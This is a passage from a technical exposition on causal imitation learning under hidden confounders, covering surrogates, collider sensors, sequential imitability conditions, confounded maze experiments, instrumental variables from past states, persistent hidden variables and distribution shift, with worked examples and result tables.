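Conversely, in the earlier example where an intermediate variable copies the action with a 1% chance of error, the learner can work out the effect of every action, but no policy comes close to the expert.

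When the backdoor condition fails, the recorded frequencies sometimes rescue imitation. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable S that lies on every connection between the action and the reward, hidden connections included. If the imitator reproduces the distribution of S, it also reproduces the distribution of the reward. With two actions and a surrogate that is 0 or 1, the imitator should play 1 with probability

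π(1) = [P(S=1) − P(S=1|do(0))] / [P(S=1|do(1)) − P(S=1|do(0))]

The learner needs the effect of the action on S, which confounding may distort. It can still compute this effect if the action influences S only through another recorded variable W that the hidden cause does not touch:

P(s|do(x)) = Σ_w P(w|x) · Σ_{x′} P(s|x′,w) · P(x′)

In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 in 82% of the expert's cases. An imitator that always plays 0 matches that rate, while a clone would get the outcome 1 only about 70% of the time.

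The formula gives a valid probability only if the expert's frequency lies between the two imposed frequencies. If the expert exploits the hidden variable well, its frequency falls outside that range. In the coin example, each imposed action earns 0.5 and the expert earns 1, so no mixture of the two actions can match the expert. Once the learner has accepted the diagram, it can check the range without further assumptions.

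### When an extra input does harm

Colliders can make it unsafe to give an imitator every recorded variable, as a small example by Tagor and colleagues shows. A robot chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds three times out of four in any weather, and an exposed route, which always succeeds in calm weather and never in wind. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, and nobody observes it. The expert takes whichever route the robot happens to be facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The imitator can't observe which way the robot faces, but it has a compass that the wind deflects.

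Both the robot's orientation and the wind affect the compass, so the compass is a collider. Conditioning on it creates a link between the expert's choice and the wind, and the imitator learns this link as if it were part of the expert's rule.

| Policy | Wind in 1/4 of cases | Wind in 3/4 of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that uses the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
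| Expert's most common choice, given the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

In the original weather, using the compass lowers performance so little that the loss could be mistaken for sampling noise. The loss is much larger when the wind picks up. Tagor and colleagues prove that methods that only reweight the demonstrated situations cannot fix the problem. These methods change how much each compass reading counts, but the error is in the choice the imitator makes after each reading.

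Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in modified highway data that also recorded the braking of a car on the left. A clone that ignored this variable reproduced the distribution of the expert's reward almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002. When the clone used the variable, the distance rose to 0.29.

### Several decisions in a row

A diagram can also allow a learner to compute the effect of a whole sequence of actions while no policy imitates the expert. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example with two fair coins, U_1 and U_2:

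- X_1 = U_1 (the expert's first action)
- Z = U_1 xor U_2 (a recorded signal)
- X_2 = Z (the expert's second action)
- Y = 1 if X_1 xor X_2 equals U_2, and 0 otherwise

The expert always earns 1. The second action alone is not a problem, since the imitator sees Z and can copy the rule X_2 = Z. But the imitator must choose its first action without seeing U_1. In the demonstrations, the first action and the signal together reveal U_2. They no longer do when the imitator replaces the first action with its own guess, and its expected reward is 0.5 whatever it does.

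Kumor and colleagues therefore check the actions from last to first, in a diagram where the later actions already follow the imitator's rules. For each action, either some set of earlier recorded variables must block every noncausal path from it to the reward, or the action must no longer affect the reward once the imitator controls the later ones.

The second test, a recursive condition, allows a later action to make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose the imitator can't copy the expert's first action, which matters only because it changes a variable the expert uses to choose the second. If the imitator can base its second action on a different variable, the bad first action does no harm. The condition is necessary and sufficient, and Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs in polynomial time whenever they exist.

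They also sampled 10,000 random models for each of several small diagrams. In a diagram where the second action can repair the first, clones that used the inputs chosen by the condition differed from the expert's expected reward by 0.04% on average, about the level of sampling error. Clones that used every available variable differed by 0.26%. In a diagram where imitation is impossible, the average difference was only 0.19%. When the condition fails, there is some model in which no imitator can match the expert, but the gap may be small in typical models.

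Kumor and colleagues call supplying the diagram a fundamental requirement. Data can refute some diagrams, because a missing arrow between recorded variables often implies a testable independence. But a missing link between the action and an unrecorded reward, which is the link at issue in the card model, implies no testable independence.

### Imitation in confounded mazes

Tagor and colleagues apply the condition to much longer tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", crosses a maze in gusts of wind and a humanoid robot crosses one during earth tremors. The expert ant observes its orientation, while the imitator has the deflected compass. The expert humanoid observes the velocity of its centre of mass, while the imitator has a vibration sensor that the tremors disturb. The causal methods ignore the compass and the vibration sensor, and the other methods use every input.

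Episodes last up to 1,000 steps for the ant and 2,000 for the humanoid. The exact algorithm is impractical at that length, and the sets of inputs it returns grow with every step. Tagor and colleagues instead run it on a process of k + 1 steps and slide the resulting window along the episode. This is valid if the same structure repeats at every step and no relevant dependence reaches back more than k steps. Dependence can reach back further than any single arrow does. In one of their counterexamples, every arrow spans one step, but a chain of hidden causes opens a path that the imitator can close only with a variable from two steps back.

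The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached the goal. The last column is for the best of four methods without causal correction.

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal soft Q imitation | Causal inverse soft-Q | Best non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
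| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

A successful run takes the ant about 300 steps in the medium maze and 700 in the large one, and it takes the humanoid more than 1,000 in its medium maze. Over runs this long, causal cloning drifts off the expert's path and can't get back. Causal GAIL learned to navigate only about the first two thirds of the large ant maze.

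The two newer algorithms store and reuse their experience, and pass value from later steps to earlier ones. Soft Q imitation assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the imitator's own. Inverse soft-Q learning fits a value function whose implied rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour. Averaged over the four mazes, soft Q imitation reaches 93% of the expert's success rate and inverse soft-Q learning reaches 75%. The last row deserves little weight because it is based on 100 episodes per learned policy and most of its differences are within sampling error.

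The backdoor theorem doesn't cover these results. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the ant's orientation breaks the condition for full imitability, so dropping the compass is a well-motivated approximation. The wind also stays constant during each gust, and a gust longer than the sliding window would violate the assumption behind using one.

Tagor and colleagues obtained the near-zero scores in the last column after changing the distribution of the wind and the tremors between training and testing. Before the change, the non-causal versions of GAIL and the two newer algorithms performed about as well as the causal ones. The maze results therefore show how badly a misleading sensor can hurt performance when hidden conditions change, but not that ordinary imitation fails while conditions stay the same. They also confirm that a learner can't detect this kind of confounding from its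 own training scores.

### Past states as instruments

Hidden noise in the recorded actions causes a different problem. Let S_t be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The driver steers back half that distance at every step, and a crosswind pushes the car too. The recorded sideways movement X_t includes both:

- X_t = −0.5 · S_t + E_t
- S_{t+1} = S_t + X_t
- E_t = V_t + V_{t−1}

The V's are independent gusts with mean 0 and variance 1, and each gust pushes the car for two steps.

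A clone that regresses X_t on S_t gets the driver's rule wrong. A gust that has just pushed the car off centre is often still pushing, so the driver's correction looks weaker than it is. Here the variance of S_t is 4 and its covariance with E_t is 1, so even with unlimited data the estimated coefficient is −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25. The clone therefore steers back half as hard as the driver. In the same wind, its mean squared distance from the centre is 8, compared with 4 for the driver.

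An instrumental variable helps to predict S_t, is unrelated to the noise E_t, and influences X_t only through S_t. The previous state S_{t−1} meets all three requirements, because it was fixed before either of the gusts in E_t began. Dividing two covariances gives

Cov(X_t, S_{t−1}) / Cov(S_t, S_{t−1}) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

which is the driver's true rule. The learner needs neither the rewards nor a record of the wind. The general version looks for a function h such that the average of X_t − h(S_t) is zero for every value of the instrument. Tagor and colleagues describe a 2025 method, DML-IL, that solves conditions of this type with flexible regression.

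The wind in this example is noise the driver doesn't react to, so the imitator should remove its effect from the estimated rule. If the driver brakes on seeing a tail light, that reaction is part of the skill, and the imitator should keep it. Mistaking one kind of hidden variable for the other harms the imitation. For example, if the driver had seen each gust coming and countersteered, an instrument that removed this reaction along with the noise would make the imitator drive worse.

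*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* handles both kinds together, provided that the history contains everything the expert sees. Its bound on the imitator's shortfall is of order T²ε, where ε is the learning error. One factor of T counts the opportunities for a mistake, and the other counts the later rewards that a mistake can reduce. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1/T.

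The assumption about the history excludes the card model, in which the expert sees a fresh card at every step. An instrumental method applied to demonstrations from that model would recover at best the expert's average action in each state. The resulting policy would be another clone, with no protection against the worst case.

The learner can partly check whether an instrument is valid by comparing estimates from different lags. Suppose each gust lasts three steps instead of two. The previous state is then an invalid instrument and gives a coefficient of −0.34, while the state before it is still valid and gives −0.5. The disagreement shows that at least one instrument is invalid. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are valid, because a wind that blows throughout the trip could bias both estimates. With an older state, the noise is more likely to have died out, but the estimate needs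 more data because older states predict the current one less well. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* allows a hidden variable to affect several successive choices, so finding the right lag is an important part of the problem.

### Hidden variables that last

A confounded Markov decision process redraws its hidden variable at every step, so the history doesn't help an imitator. But many real hidden variables, such as a patient's income or a car's worn brakes, stay the same for a whole episode, and a policy that uses the history may be able to infer them.

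Suppose the coin U in the coin example is tossed only once per episode. The expert plays "not U" at every step, so it repeats the same action throughout the episode and always earns 1. For a clone that conditions on the history, the previous action perfectly predicts the expert's next one. When the clone acts for itself, it guesses at the first step and then repeats its guess, so it is right at every step in half the episodes and wrong at every step in the rest.

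Unlike the expert's past actions, the imitator's own actions aren't evidence about the coin. The same is true in the two-decision example of Kumor and colleagues. Tagor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods trained on stored data tend to rely on features such as past actions, and that sequence models trained on their own behaviour can recover the expert's behaviour in the long run.

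History helps only if something the imitator observes depends on the coin. Suppose that before every action a signal shows the coin's value, with an independent 20% chance of error each time. The learner tabulates which action the expert took after each sequence of signals, leaves the past actions out, and picks the more frequent one. This amounts to a majority vote over the signals:

| Signals seen | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
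|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right action | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

The chances of error over all steps add up to 8/9, so the imitator's expected total loss is less than one reward, however long the episode lasts. If the environment tossed a new coin at every step, the old signals would be useless and the imitator would lose an average of 0.2 rewards per step, or 20 in 100 steps.

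Demonstrations can partly show whether a hidden variable persists from one step to the next. If it is drawn afresh at each step, earlier states and actions don't help predict the expert's next action once the current state is known. So if they do help, something outside the recorded state persists.

They can also show how much of the expert's behavior the history leaves unexplained. Suppose that after a given series of signals, the expert takes action x with probability p. An imitator that takes x falls short of the expert at that step by at most 1 − p, because the two differ only when the expert would have acted otherwise, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After 15 signals the expert takes the majority action 99.6% of the time on average, so the imitator's average loss at that step is at most 0.004. This bound holds whatever else is hidden and requires no knowledge of the reward. But it assumes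 that the imitator's actions don't affect the signals. If they did, early mistakes could lead to histories that the expert never produced.

Persistence alone isn't enough to make imitation possible. Without the signal, the coin keeps its value for the whole episode, but the imitator has no usable evidence of that value and earns 0.5 at every step.

### When the hidden variable's distribution changes

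An imitator may also face a different mix of hidden conditions from the one in the demonstrations. Tagor and colleagues cite work by Tennenholtz and colleagues (2022) on such shifts. The coin example shows why only some of these shifts are harmful.

Suppose U is 1 in 90% of the recorded episodes but in only 10% of the later ones. With the signals, the imitator starts by expecting U = 1 and needs at least two more signals for 0 than for 1 before it considers U = 0 more likely. Its expected total loss per episode is 2.6 rewards, up from 0.41 if the mix had stayed the same. The loss still doesn't grow with the length of the episode, because the signals eventually outweigh the outdated expectation.

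Without the signals, the imitator does best under the old mix by always playing 0, which earns 0.9 per step. Under the new mix, always playing 0 earns 0.1, while the expert still earns 1. An imitator that must allow for any mix can't be guaranteed more than 0.5. If it plays 1 with probability p, it earns p when U is 0 and 1 − p when U is 1, and the smaller of the two is never above 0.5.

Observing the hidden variable U at deployment may not help an imitator if the training records omit it. Suppose the expert always plays 0 in 70% of the recorded episodes and always plays 1 in the other 30%. If the imitator is also given that U is 1 in 70% of episodes and that the expert plays one fixed action for each value of U, it can infer from the matching frequencies that the expert plays 0 when U is 1. The resulting policy is perfect as long as the mix of U values stays the same.

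Now suppose U was 1 in 70% of the recorded episodes but is 1 in only 30% of the new ones, and the imitator knows only the new figure. Matching the frequencies then assigns each action to the wrong value of U, and the imitator earns 0 at every step. The imitator can't detect the error from the recorded actions, because they would look the same if the pairing were correct. A few episodes with U recorded would show which action goes with which value.
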